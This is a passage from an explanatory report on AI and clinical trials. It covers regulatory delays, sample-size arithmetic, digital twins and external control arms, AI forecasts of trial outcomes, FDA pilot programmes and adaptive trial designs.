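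In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Patel then assumed, for the sake of argument, that they would take a year. Amodei later said he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could process them. He suggested that drugs with clear and strong effects might not need all the procedures that regulators created for weak ones.

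In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that drugs now take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. Drugs with larger effects would get through somewhat faster under the present rules. To shorten the process further, he wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, so that companies can skip the corresponding experiments once the predictions prove reliable. Amodei has worked in biology, but he also runs a company that sells AI.

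### Teslo's reply

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, answered him in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She attributes the one-year prediction in the interview to Amodei, but in the transcript it is Patel who supposes it. The figure does match the one in Amodei's 2024 essay.

Teslo's main objection is that the argument confuses a trial's success rate, which depends on how good the drug is, with its speed, which depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship supplies and wait for outcomes. Most of that time stays the same however confident anyone is in the drug.

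Teslo illustrates this with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug predicts the human response. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% on average across diseases. Yet they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. They need to be this large and long because fractures are infrequent even in people at high risk, and depend on falls and age as well as bone strength. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, which Teslo attributes mainly to the cost of these trials.

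The same pressure affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers, where trials tend to be shorter, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, she expects investment to go to diseases with quick outcomes, while ageing and other slow conditions fall further behind.

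She also doubts that AI can reach near-certainty about drugs without more human data. Developers train most of their systems on data from cell and animal experiments, which capture human biology imperfectly. Small early trials could supply the missing human data, since their main purpose is to learn how a drug behaves in the body. If those trials are slow, the AI systems that depend on them will improve slowly too.

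### What a larger effect changes

Osteoporosis is a strong counterexample to the idea that reliable drugs have quick trials. But Amodei's argument rests mainly on the size of a drug's effect, which is different from its chance of success. A drug that is certain to prevent a tenth of fractures still needs an enormous trial. The sample-size formula from the previous section, with the same 5% error rate and 90% power, gives these numbers of patients per arm:

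| Share of the control arm who have the outcome during the trial | Drug prevents a quarter of cases | Drug prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 | 210 |
| 4% | 7,100 | 560 |
| 0.1% | 290,000 | 23,000 |

In every row, a trial of the stronger drug needs less than a twelfth as many patients. Amodei gets this part right. The middle row resembles osteoporosis, assuming 4% of untreated patients have a fracture within three years. A trial of a drug that prevents a quarter of fractures then needs about 14,200 patients in total, within the range Teslo reports. If the drug prevents three quarters, the trial needs about 1,100. With 3,500 patients, the trial of the stronger drug could last one year instead of three if the drug worked from the first day. Bone takes months to rebuild, so in practice the trial would have to last longer than a year.

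Existing treatments reduce this advantage. If doctors already have a drug that halves fractures, giving the control arm a placebo may be unethical. The company then has to show that its new drug lowers the rate from 2% to 1%, which takes about 6,200 patients. That is more than five times as many as a placebo trial of the same drug would need, because there are fewer fractures left to prevent. If AI produces a series of good drugs for one disease, proving that each new drug is better than the previous one will get harder.

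Even an excellent drug needs a large trial if the outcome it prevents is rare. When one person in 1,000 has the outcome during the trial, a drug that prevents three quarters of cases needs about 46,000 patients. Late outcomes are harder to study, because adding patients doesn't help if the disease takes ten years to appear in any of them. Amodei acknowledges this for ageing, which "plays out over decades", and hopes for better laboratory models and biological markers. Teslo also wants better markers, but getting bone density accepted as one took 12 years, and her history of that effort suggests that institutions may delay markers longer than science does.

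Conditions were almost ideal for testing the COVID-19 vaccines quickly. About 43,000 people took part in the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, and 170 of them fell ill with COVID-19 during the period counted in the analysis, 162 on placebo and eight on the vaccine. The effect was very large and appeared within weeks, and the virus was spreading so widely that the cases accumulated in less than four months. Even so, approval after two months would have come before this result. The vaccine received an emergency authorization in December 2020 and full US approval in August 2021.

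A smaller trial also reveals less about safety. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 500. A trial with 2,700 people on the drug will almost certainly include at least one such case, but a trial with 210 has only about a one-in-three chance. Missing the harm may not matter much for a fatal disease, because a drug that saves many lives is worth a small risk. For a mild or chronic disease, the harm could decide whether the drug is worth taking. A large benefit does not reduce the number of patients needed to find the harm.

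A one-year trial is therefore realistic for a drug whose benefit is large and appears soon, in a disease where bad outcomes are common. Some infections and aggressive cancers fit that description. A much better drug could bring osteoporosis trials closer to one year, but dementia prevention trials are unlikely to get that short without an earlier endpoint.

### "Dead time" and trials in real time

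Makary said in April 2026 that an average of 45% of the time between phase 1 and the application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. He said the share had risen from 25% to 35% and then 45%, and that one application had run to 66 million pages, according to Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines*.

Axios cites no study for the 45% figure, which depends on what counts as dead time. A company that pauses after phase 2 may be waiting for a form, but it may also be choosing a dose or raising money. Subtracting one year for the final review from Amodei's seven to eight years leaves six or seven, and if the 45% is right, about three of those would be dead time. In the 12-year example, eliminating all of it would save several times as much time as making discovery another ten times faster.

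The FDA's first response was to start two real-time trials. Normally hospitals send their data to the company, which analyses it and submits it to the agency after the phase ends. In a real-time trial, the FDA and the company agree in advance which safety signals and endpoints matter, and reviewers receive them while the trial is running. AI is meant to help send them, according to BMJ Group's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals*. The two trials are AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. The FDA hopes that following results as they arrive will shorten or remove the pause between phases.

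Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, told reporters that this could save as much as 20% to 40% of overall trial time. By the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial. So far, this shows that the data can be sent this way, but not that it leads to faster decisions. The agency also planned a larger pilot, and companies and academics who commented on the plan asked for clearer objectives and specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

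Real-time reporting does not shorten the biological and statistical delays, since researchers must still wait for outcomes such as a tumour's return. It might improve the check on the drug, because reviewers would see results before the company had time to choose how to present them. The software that handles the data would need to be reliable, since an error in it could mislead the company and the regulator at once.

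### Operation TrialBlazer

In June 2026 HHS, the FDA's parent department, launched Operation TrialBlazer, which concentrates on the period before and during the first human tests. Its roadmap attributes part of the delay to the FDA, which has not made clear what a company needs for a phase 1 trial. Companies therefore submit too much, for fear that the agency will block the trial. Some describe how they would manufacture the drug for sale, years before they know whether it works. Others collect more than six months of data on the drug's shelf life when they only need enough to cover the trial.

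The FDA has begun to publish clearer requirements. It may also accept toxicity tests in one animal species instead of two in some cases, or fewer animal tests for drugs of a familiar type. HHS expects companies to save as much as 6 to 12 months. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), a trade magazine, advised readers to treat that saving as a policy objective because nobody has demonstrated it yet.

Even saving the full 12 months would shorten a 12-year process only modestly. The saving could weaken the check, depending on which data companies leave out. Shelf-life data for a product that may never go on sale doesn't protect the volunteers in a phase 1 trial. Testing in a second animal species sometimes does, because it can reveal that a drug is toxic even though the first species tolerated it. An AI-designed molecule of an unfamiliar type is a poor candidate for skipping this test.

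After the FDA allows a trial, hospitals still have to open it. The National Cancer Institute recommends that this take no more than 90 days, but HHS cites data showing that it can take well over 160. Negotiating the budget alone can take months, and companies often change the trial plan during the talks. In an earlier HHS study, 45% of such changes were judged at least somewhat avoidable. Standard contracts and simpler trial plans would help without any advance in AI.

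### The expedited pilot for first human tests

The FDA also wants to change how companies prepare their applications. Under a pilot programme that the agency finalized in September 2026, a company works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials. The institution advises on the application and checks its parts before they go to the FDA. Companies had until October 30 to apply.

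In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who runs the FDA's centre for biological products, described how the agency's expedited IND pilot is meant to work. Animal results are usually ready first, then manufacturing data, then the trial plan. Companies now hold everything back until the last part is finished. In the pilot, a company can submit each part when it is ready and correct problems along the way, while the institution starts the ethics review and the hospital contracts. The formal 30-day review begins only when the last part arrives. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot is more about what happens before those 30 days than about speeding them up.

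Most of the time saved would come from doing steps in parallel, so in principle the FDA would lose no evidence. The weak point is that the institution helps the company write the application, checks the result and may later run the trial, so it has reasons to want the trial to go ahead. The arrangement is safe as long as FDA reviewers examine the data as closely as before, but riskier if a busy agency starts to rely on the institution's judgement.

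### Australia and China

In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, whose experts also review the science and the toxicity data. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the review. Trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan, according to HHS. Teslo estimates from informal interviews with industry leaders that Australia is about twice as fast as the United States. Teslo would like the United States to adopt a similar system for most phase 1 trials of conventional drugs. The FDA has asked Congress for a faster, risk-based route for some phase 1 trials (Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, 2026).

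Chinese regulators still review trials, but companies must commit to starting a trial within 12 weeks of applying. Mikhail says phase 1 trials take nine months in China and may take up to two years in the United States. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* gives averages of seven months in China and 17 or more in the United States, with costs 32% to 52% lower in China. For some advanced treatments, such as gene therapies, Chinese researchers can begin human tests on their own initiative, which HHS says sacrifices some oversight and quality control.

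The FDA's 30-day initial review explains little of the difference, since HHS describes it as comparable in length to those in China and Australia. The larger gaps come from preparation before the review and from ethics approval and contracts after it, so the United States could catch up a good deal without giving up the review.

That review has some value, though it doesn't guarantee safety. In 2006 six healthy men in London suffered organ failure after their first dose of an experimental antibody, TGN1412, in a trial that the British regulator had authorized. European regulators then advised researchers testing risky new drugs to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. A national regulator is well placed to spread such lessons because it sees far more trials than an ethics committee does and receives confidential data from many companies, including data on drugs that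 failed. Teslo would let the FDA step in for high-risk products such as new gene therapies. These should probably include AI-designed molecules for targets that no earlier drug has acted on.

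## Simulated patients, digital twins and external control arms

Even with faster contracts and earlier reviews, a company must still recruit hundreds or thousands of patients, often half of them for the control arm. Several companies now offer computer predictions that would reduce the number of patients needed. They market these as "virtual patients" or "digital twins", but the terms cover products that do very different things.

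A company can simulate a trial to choose a dose or to decide whether a real trial is worth running. It can predict how each patient in a randomized trial would fare without the drug, and use the predictions to make the result more precise. It can also replace the control arm, or even the whole trial, with predictions or past patients. Only this third use removes the comparison between randomly assigned people.

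### Simulations before the real trial

An in-silico trial is a computer simulation of how a group of patients would respond to a treatment. When a company uses one to plan a real trial, the real trial's results can expose the simulation's mistakes.

FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists a June 2026 draft on using quantitative systems pharmacology to choose the first dose given to people. This method uses equations to describe how a drug binds its target and how the body reacts. The aim is to find the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect. The developers of TGN1412, the antibody that caused organ failure in six volunteers, had based the first human dose on one that monkeys tolerated, but human immune cells reacted far more strongly.

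Regulators have occasionally let a simulation replace an experiment. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator contains 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, who differ in how their bodies absorb sugar and respond to insulin. After testing their software in the simulator, developers still had to run small human trials.

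In a 2018 experiment called VICTRE, FDA researchers simulated an entire imaging trial. They generated 2,986 virtual patients, simulated breast X-rays of each with two kinds of machine, and used software instead of radiologists to look for tumours. The newer three-dimensional method detected more, which agreed with an earlier trial in real women.

Both simulations were based on unusually well-established science. Physicists understand X-rays well, and researchers have measured the effects of insulin for decades. For most new drugs, the main uncertainty is whether acting on the target will help patients, and researchers can't build the answer into a simulation if nobody knows it.

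### Digital twins that sharpen a randomized trial

A digital twin is a model's prediction of how a particular patient would fare, usually without the experimental treatment. In an Alzheimer's trial, some patients decline quickly and others barely change, and this variation can hide a drug's effect. If a model can predict part of the variation from age, test scores and brain scans, statisticians can adjust for that part and estimate the effect more precisely.

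The best-known method is prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, from the American company Unlearn. Schuler and colleagues set out the mathematics in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020). In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts the method for the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials whose endpoint is a continuous measurement, such as a test score.

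First, the developers train a model on control patients from past trials and other studies. The model learns to predict a patient's outcome on placebo from information collected before treatment. Next, they check how closely its predictions match real outcomes in patients it was not trained on, and use that figure to decide how many people the new trial needs. The company then runs the trial with random assignment as usual. At the end, statisticians fit this equation to the results:

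Outcome = constant + drug effect × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + weight × predicted outcome + unexplained variation

The drug effect and the weight are estimated together from the trial data. Before comparing the arms, the analysis adjusts for differences in how much patients were likely to decline.

For a continuous endpoint, the number of patients needed in each arm without any adjustment is:

n = 2 × (a + b)² × σ² / d²

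Here a and b are again 1.96 and 1.28, for a 5% type I error and 90% power. The standard deviation σ measures how much patients vary, and d is the difference the trial should detect. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is ρ, the predictions explain a share ρ² of the variance. Adjusting for them replaces σ² with σ² × (1 − ρ²), so the required sample falls by a fraction of about ρ².

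For example, the patients' scores might have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the drug might slow the decline by 2 points.

| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Reduction in sample | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 336 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 306 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 252 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 171 |

These reductions in sample size are relative to a trial with no adjustment, but statisticians already adjust for simple measurements such as a patient's score at the start of the trial. If that score has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and the digital twin's prediction has a correlation of 0.5, the twin reduces the sample by only a further 11%. The EMA therefore expects companies to compare PROCOVA with ordinary adjustment before choosing it. It sees the main advantage where the relationship between the measurements and the outcome is not a straight line.

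### Why a bad twin does little harm

Suppose the model predicts that every patient will decline by 5 points more than they really would. Because patients are assigned at random, both arms have the same error, and it cancels out of the comparison. If the predictions are worthless, their weight in the equation is close to zero and the result is almost the same as without them. The EMA agreed that the false-positive rate does not depend on which model a company uses or how well the model performs.

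This holds as long as the trial is reasonably large, the developers finalise the model without using the trial's results, and the model uses only information from before treatment. A company that adjusted its model after seeing who had improved could bias the result in favour of its drug.

A bad model can still cause a trial to miss a drug that works. If investigators plan for a correlation of 0.7 and recruit 171 patients per arm, but the true correlation is 0.3, power falls from 90% to about 68%. Complex models are prone to such drops in correlation because they can learn quirks of their training data that don't recur in new patients. Unlearn's handbook therefore tells statisticians to plan with a lower correlation than they measured.

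Regulators do not need to trust or understand the AI model used in PROCOVA, because random assignment protects the trial's result from the model's errors. The savings are moderate. According to Yicai's *“AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026), a Chinese report on the market for virtual patients, Unlearn's method has reduced control arms by 23% in Alzheimer's disease and 38% in Parkinson's, or about 12% and 19% fewer patients in total if the two arms would otherwise have been equal in size.

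Enrolling fewer patients also means collecting less information about side effects, and better predictions of memory scores don't replace that information. The EMA accepts a smaller sample only if the trial remains large enough for its other purposes. It also declined to endorse prediction models in general, because a model trained on old trials may fail once the standard treatment changes. European regulators said at a May 2026 meeting with industry statisticians that few companies were using such predicted scores so far (EFSPI, 2026).

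### When past patients replace the control arm

In an external control arm, the comparison patients come from past trials or health records, so everyone in the new trial can receive the drug. This appeals to patients who don't want a placebo, and to companies studying diseases so rare that they struggle to fill two arms. But patients aren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so any other difference between the groups can look like an effect of the drug.

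Patients in a trial may differ from those in an external control arm. People who join trials are often fitter than those in hospital records, and they have to survive long enough after diagnosis to enrol. They may also receive better care, especially at a leading hospital. If the comparison patients fell ill ten years earlier, they may have missed newer treatments or been diagnosed at a later stage. The measurements may differ too, because trial doctors examine patients on a fixed schedule, while health records contain only what a busy doctor wrote down. Statisticians can adjust only for recorded differences.

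A larger study makes this problem worse. Suppose 40% of past patients died, but better care has since reduced that to 30%, and the new drug does nothing. A comparison of 200 treated patients with 200 past patients has about a 56% chance of a statistically significant result in the drug's favour. With 1,000 in each group, the chance is more than 99%. A randomized trial would have a 2.5% chance at either size.

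External controls work best when a disease takes a predictable course and the drug changes it dramatically. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa (Brineura) for CLN2, a rare inherited brain disease in which children lose the ability to walk and speak. The company compared 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records, and fewer of the treated children lost walking ability. Untreated children with CLN2 very rarely stop declining, so differences in care could hardly explain the result. A placebo arm would also have been hard to justify because doctors deliver the drug through a device implanted in the child's head.

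Comparisons with past patients can mislead when a disease is less predictable, as happened with high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer. Around 1990 doctors began giving women very high doses and then restoring their bone marrow with their own stored cells. In one influential study, 72% of the women were alive without a relapse after two and a half years, compared with 38% to 52% of apparently similar women in earlier trials. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment. A later randomized trial compared it with a lower dose of the same drugs. The high-dose treatment killed 33 women in the trial, and after five years 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the low-dose group were alive without a relapse, a difference well within chance.

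One likely reason for the early results is that doctors examined candidates more thoroughly and turned away women whose cancer had already spread. Women in the older trials had not had the same tests, so more of them had undetected advanced disease.

### Digital twins as the control arm

Yicai describes a trial in which 100 people with a rare disease all receive the new drug, while their 100 digital twins serve as the control arm. The twins are predictions from a model trained on past patients, so they can carry over every difference in care, time period and measurement that affects an ordinary external control arm. These differences can remain even though each patient has a matching prediction, which makes the method look more precise than using old records.

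If the pessimistic model from the earlier example predicts 5 points more decline than patients would really have had, a useless drug would now appear to prevent 5 points of decline. In PROCOVA that error appears in both arms and cancels, but here nothing offsets it. Adding more twins would not help, because they all come from the same model and share its error.

Rare diseases also have the least data for building digital twins. An industry source told Yicai that companies want twins because patients are scarce, but that this scarcity also makes reliable twins hard to build. Unlearn began with Alzheimer's disease, for which it could draw on placebo data from many past trials.

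Some statisticians prefer a compromise that adds data from past patients to a small randomized control arm. Researchers can then check whether the past patients are comparable to the randomized ones, though a small group can reveal only large discrepancies. Unlearn, which had a commercial reason to criticize methods of this kind, correctly told the EMA that they cannot strictly control the false-positive rate.

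### Can a model predict what a drug does?

To replace a whole trial, a model has to predict how patients would fare on the drug as well as without it. This is much harder, and a model can fail at it while still scoring well on ordinary accuracy measures. It may have learned only that placebo responses are large in depression, or that small trials report bigger effects, and nothing about the drug.

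*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tests whether models that simulate trials are predicting the drug's effect. The models predicted the difference in outcome for 9,996 comparisons between trial arms, taken from 7,207 completed trials, first with the drug's name and description and then without them. If a model's predictions were just as good without this information, it had not been predicting the drug's effect.

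A conventional machine-learning model trained on the trial registry made worse predictions when the drug was named. Compared with guessing the average result for every trial, it reduced error by 30% with the drug hidden and only 21% with it named. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, reduced error by 46% with the drug hidden and 57% with it named. Knowing the drug therefore removed about a fifth of its remaining error, when up to about four fifths could in principle have been removed. For two weaker language models, knowing the drug removed about 8% of the remaining error, close to the limit of what the test could detect.

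The larger model did respond sensibly to the treatment: when Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two arms, its prediction changed direction in 86% of cases. The test may also understate what the model had learned, since the rest of a trial plan often reveals the drug. Another model correctly identified the hidden drug's class 45% of the time, against 2% by chance. But the larger model was badly overconfident, as the ranges it gave as 90% certain contained the true result only about 70% of the time.

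A newer model might do better, but even a large improvement in average accuracy would not make simulation a safe substitute for a trial, because regulators would need to know which individual predictions to believe. Koyun found that an error limit set using older trials did not hold for newer ones. He argues against using registry-trained simulators to replace or shrink control arms. His result doesn't count against PROCOVA, which only needs predictions of how patients fare without the drug.

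### How well AI forecasts trial results

Companies can still use an imperfect forecast to decide which trials to fund. To measure how good forecasts are, researchers must be sure the model hasn't already seen the result. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for any early mention of each trial's outcome, including in press releases and blog posts, and kept only trials with no public result before a set date.

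Language models were asked to predict whether a treatment would be significantly better than its comparison, and their answers were scored so that guessing would earn 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 71% on the first set of trials and 74% on the second. Simple statistical models scored 58% to 68%, but on the second set they beat the language models at predicting whether a trial would meet its endpoint. The language models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

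The study also shows how misleading a test score can be when answers leak into a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on endpoint questions in the first set, which dates from before its training data ended, but 58% in the second set, which came afterward.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results*, trained models to predict in which arm of a trial serious adverse events would be more common. Their best model scored 77.6% on a ranking measure where chance gives 50%. Such predictions could help a safety board decide what to watch for, but they are far from good enough to replace monitoring.

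Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes a simulation of VESALIUS-CV, a large trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. The model predicted that the drug would cut the rate of major heart problems by 22%, and the trial found 25%. An earlier trial of evolocumab in 27,564 people had already found a 20% reduction in a similar combination of outcomes, so a prediction that repeated that figure would have been almost as close.

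### Five out of six

*AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen. The company says it uses DNA data to simulate people who fit a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them. In July it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. By October six of those trials had results, and the company had forecast five of them correctly.

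Because Reuters had the forecasts in advance, BioinvestGPT could not have changed them afterwards. Some were also not obvious. For example, BioinvestGPT expected Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran to show no significant benefit, while Novartis's chief executive predicted $5 billion in peak annual sales. The drug failed, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value.

Even so, six trials are too few to establish how accurate the method is. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. BioinvestGPT also chose which forecasts to share, and may have picked the ones it was most confident in. Its forecast of "weak clinical benefit" for the heart drug Wainua leaves some room for argument about what counts as correct. It would take about 40 forecasts to reliably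 tell a company that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

BioinvestGPT predicts that Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab will fail in two phase 3 trials and that zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, will fail in phase 2 trials for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Beasley that he has "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism and doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions. Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026) reports that BioinvestGPT's self-reported overall accuracy is now above 90% and that it has published forecasts for ten more trials by Nordic companies. Forecasts published in advance would eventually establish how accurate such predictions are, provided every miss is counted.

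Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, suggested to Beasley that within a few years it may be unethical to put patients through a trial that AI predicts will fail, though he thinks human trials will still be necessary. Cancelling a trial can spare volunteers a useless drug, but the company then never learns whether the forecast was wrong. In tests on 22 past heart trials, the model behind the evolocumab forecast identified 89% of the successes, so a company that followed its predictions would have abandoned about one in nine treatments that worked. Diana Gallagher of Biogen gave a reason to expect such errors in lupus: only two biologic drugs have won approval, so a model trained on past results may predict failure for almost anything.

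### What regulators ask of a model

The FDA set out its approach to AI predictions in draft guidance in January 2025. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it, which the agency calls the context of use. The company then assesses the risk, plans suitable tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) explains that the risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

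The same model can need very different amounts of testing, depending on how much influence it has on the decision. An Alzheimer's model that supplies PROCOVA scores has limited influence, because randomized patients provide the comparison. If a company used that model as the whole control arm, approval could depend on it. Setting requirements this way is sensible, but it leaves open how much testing is enough when a model's influence is greatest.

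The document is still a draft. The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists the January 2025 version alongside ten principles of good AI practice from January 2026, which the FDA issued jointly with the EMA (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made it uncertain how quickly its AI plans will advance.

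An international guideline, ICH M15, applies similar ideas to the wider use of models in drug development, including older equation-based models. It comes from the council where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. The FDA issued it in June 2026, and Yicai reports that it allows evidence from models to supplement other evidence supporting a regulatory decision. Five days later, Chinese authorities encouraged companies to use virtual patients to improve trial designs before real trials begin. Neither step made simulation a general substitute for a pivotal trial.

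### Naming the uncertainty

In August 2026 Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer who advises regulators, proposed a broader rule in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. Under their rule, regulators would name the uncertainty that each major piece of evidence they demand is meant to resolve. They would accept a validated model, a laboratory analysis or a smaller study if it could resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomized trial when nothing else could.

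Epstein and Niazi's example of a test that may be unnecessary is a patient trial of a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine. Chemists can compare the copy with the original in such detail that another trial of effectiveness may add little. At the other extreme, they write that "no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a real trial" of an Alzheimer's drug whose target nobody has validated in people.

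The rule would make it easier to drop tests that are done only out of habit, and harder for a company to use AI as an excuse to drop the others. Its weakness is that trials also reveal problems nobody thought to list. Regulators could list liver damage as an uncertainty and accept a good model of it, then miss heart damage that a trial would have revealed. For a new type of drug, the list should therefore include unexpected effects, which at present can be found only by giving the drug to people.

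### When the simulator shares the designer's mistake

BioinvestGPT's one wrong prediction was about pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood called lipoprotein(a). Genetic studies had linked high levels of the particle to heart disease, so lowering it seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. Fidler (2026) reported in *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class* that the drug lowered the particle but did not protect the heart, a surprise with consequences for a whole class of drugs. BioinvestGPT's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, told Beasley that "we got the mechanism wrong". The simulation had made the same prediction as the drug's developers, and it took a trial in patients to show that both were wrong.

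A simulator's support for an AI-designed drug is useful only if the simulator and the AI designer tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of the designer's drugs work, and an independent simulator passes 90% of the working drugs and 10% of the useless ones. Half of the drugs that pass will then work. But a simulator trained on the same papers and databases as the designer may share its errors and pass nearly everything it proposes. In that case, only about 10% of the drugs that pass would work.

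A simulator that was accurate for past drugs could still fail on drugs designed by AI. An AI designer may search millions of molecules for the ones that score best, and some will score well only because the scoring model is wrong about them. A simulator that makes similar errors could be wrong about the same molecules.

Epstein and Niazi want developers to test models against patient outcomes instead of other models. This would avoid circular validation where such outcomes exist, but for a new target they don't exist yet. If the published research is wrong about TNIK, the protein that rentosertib blocks, a simulator trained on that research will be wrong about it too, and would predict that the drug improves patients' breathing whether or not it does.

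## Adaptive and platform trials

New drugs still need trials in patients, but adaptive and platform trials can be faster than conventional ones. In a conventional trial, investigators fix the number of patients at the start and analyse the results at the end, even if the answer was clear halfway through. In an adaptive trial, they write rules in advance for changing the design as results arrive. A platform trial stays open for years and tests several drugs, which enter and leave at different times. Both designs can still compare randomly assigned groups, so judging a drug doesn't require trusting a model of the disease.

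### Interim looks

The simplest adaptation is to analyse the results early and stop if the drug clearly works. But every extra analysis increases the chance of a false success. If investigators test a useless drug five times at equal intervals, each time at the usual 5% level, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 14%. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same problem, with error rates above 8% for two analyses and 11% for four.

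The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians set the thresholds so that a useless drug has a 5% chance of crossing any of them during the trial. The table gives three common sets of thresholds for five equally spaced looks, with some values from *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. The trial can stop for success if its p-value is below the entry for that look. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

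| Share of results available | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains Pocock's method and O'Brien and Fleming's. Both measure the difference between the arms in standard errors, which show how much an estimate varies by chance. Pocock's method requires a difference of about 2.41 standard errors at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's requires 2.04 divided by the square root of the share of results available, which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Newer methods, called alpha-spending functions, also allow looks at irregular times.

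The trial in the earlier example needed about 3,600 patients to test a drug that cut deaths from 10% to 7%. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, it could need up to 3,700, but if the drug worked as expected, it would stop after about 2,700 on average. Pocock's thresholds would lower that average to about 2,500 but raise the maximum to more than 4,300. Most investigators prefer O'Brien–Fleming because it adds few patients if the trial runs to the end and makes it hard to stop on a handful of early results.

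### Stopping for futility

Investigators can also stop a trial when the drug has little chance of succeeding. This spares patients a useless treatment and frees money for other drugs. Stopping for this reason can't raise the false-positive rate, but it can end the trial of a working drug whose early results were weak.

The choice of stopping rule can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied several rules to the data from a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the second interim analysis, the new treatment had reduced the rate of progression or death by about 12% or 13%. The trial would have continued under the O'Brien–Fleming version, but it would have stopped for futility under the Pocock version, which planned for more patients and did this analysis after 335 events. The real trial ran to the end and found no significant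 difference, so stopping would have been the better decision.

### Changing the design midway

Investigators can re-estimate the sample size during a trial if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. If 7% of the control arm die instead of the expected 10%, a trial of a drug that prevents three in ten deaths needs about 2,700 patients per arm. With the planned 1,800, its power would fall from 90% to 76%. Statisticians can make this adjustment using the combined death rate of both arms, without knowing who received the drug, so it adds almost no bias. Enlarging the trial because the drug looks promising is riskier. In the worst case, it roughly doubles the false-positive rate if the final analysis doesn't account for the change, and anyone who learns of the increase can guess how the drug is doing.

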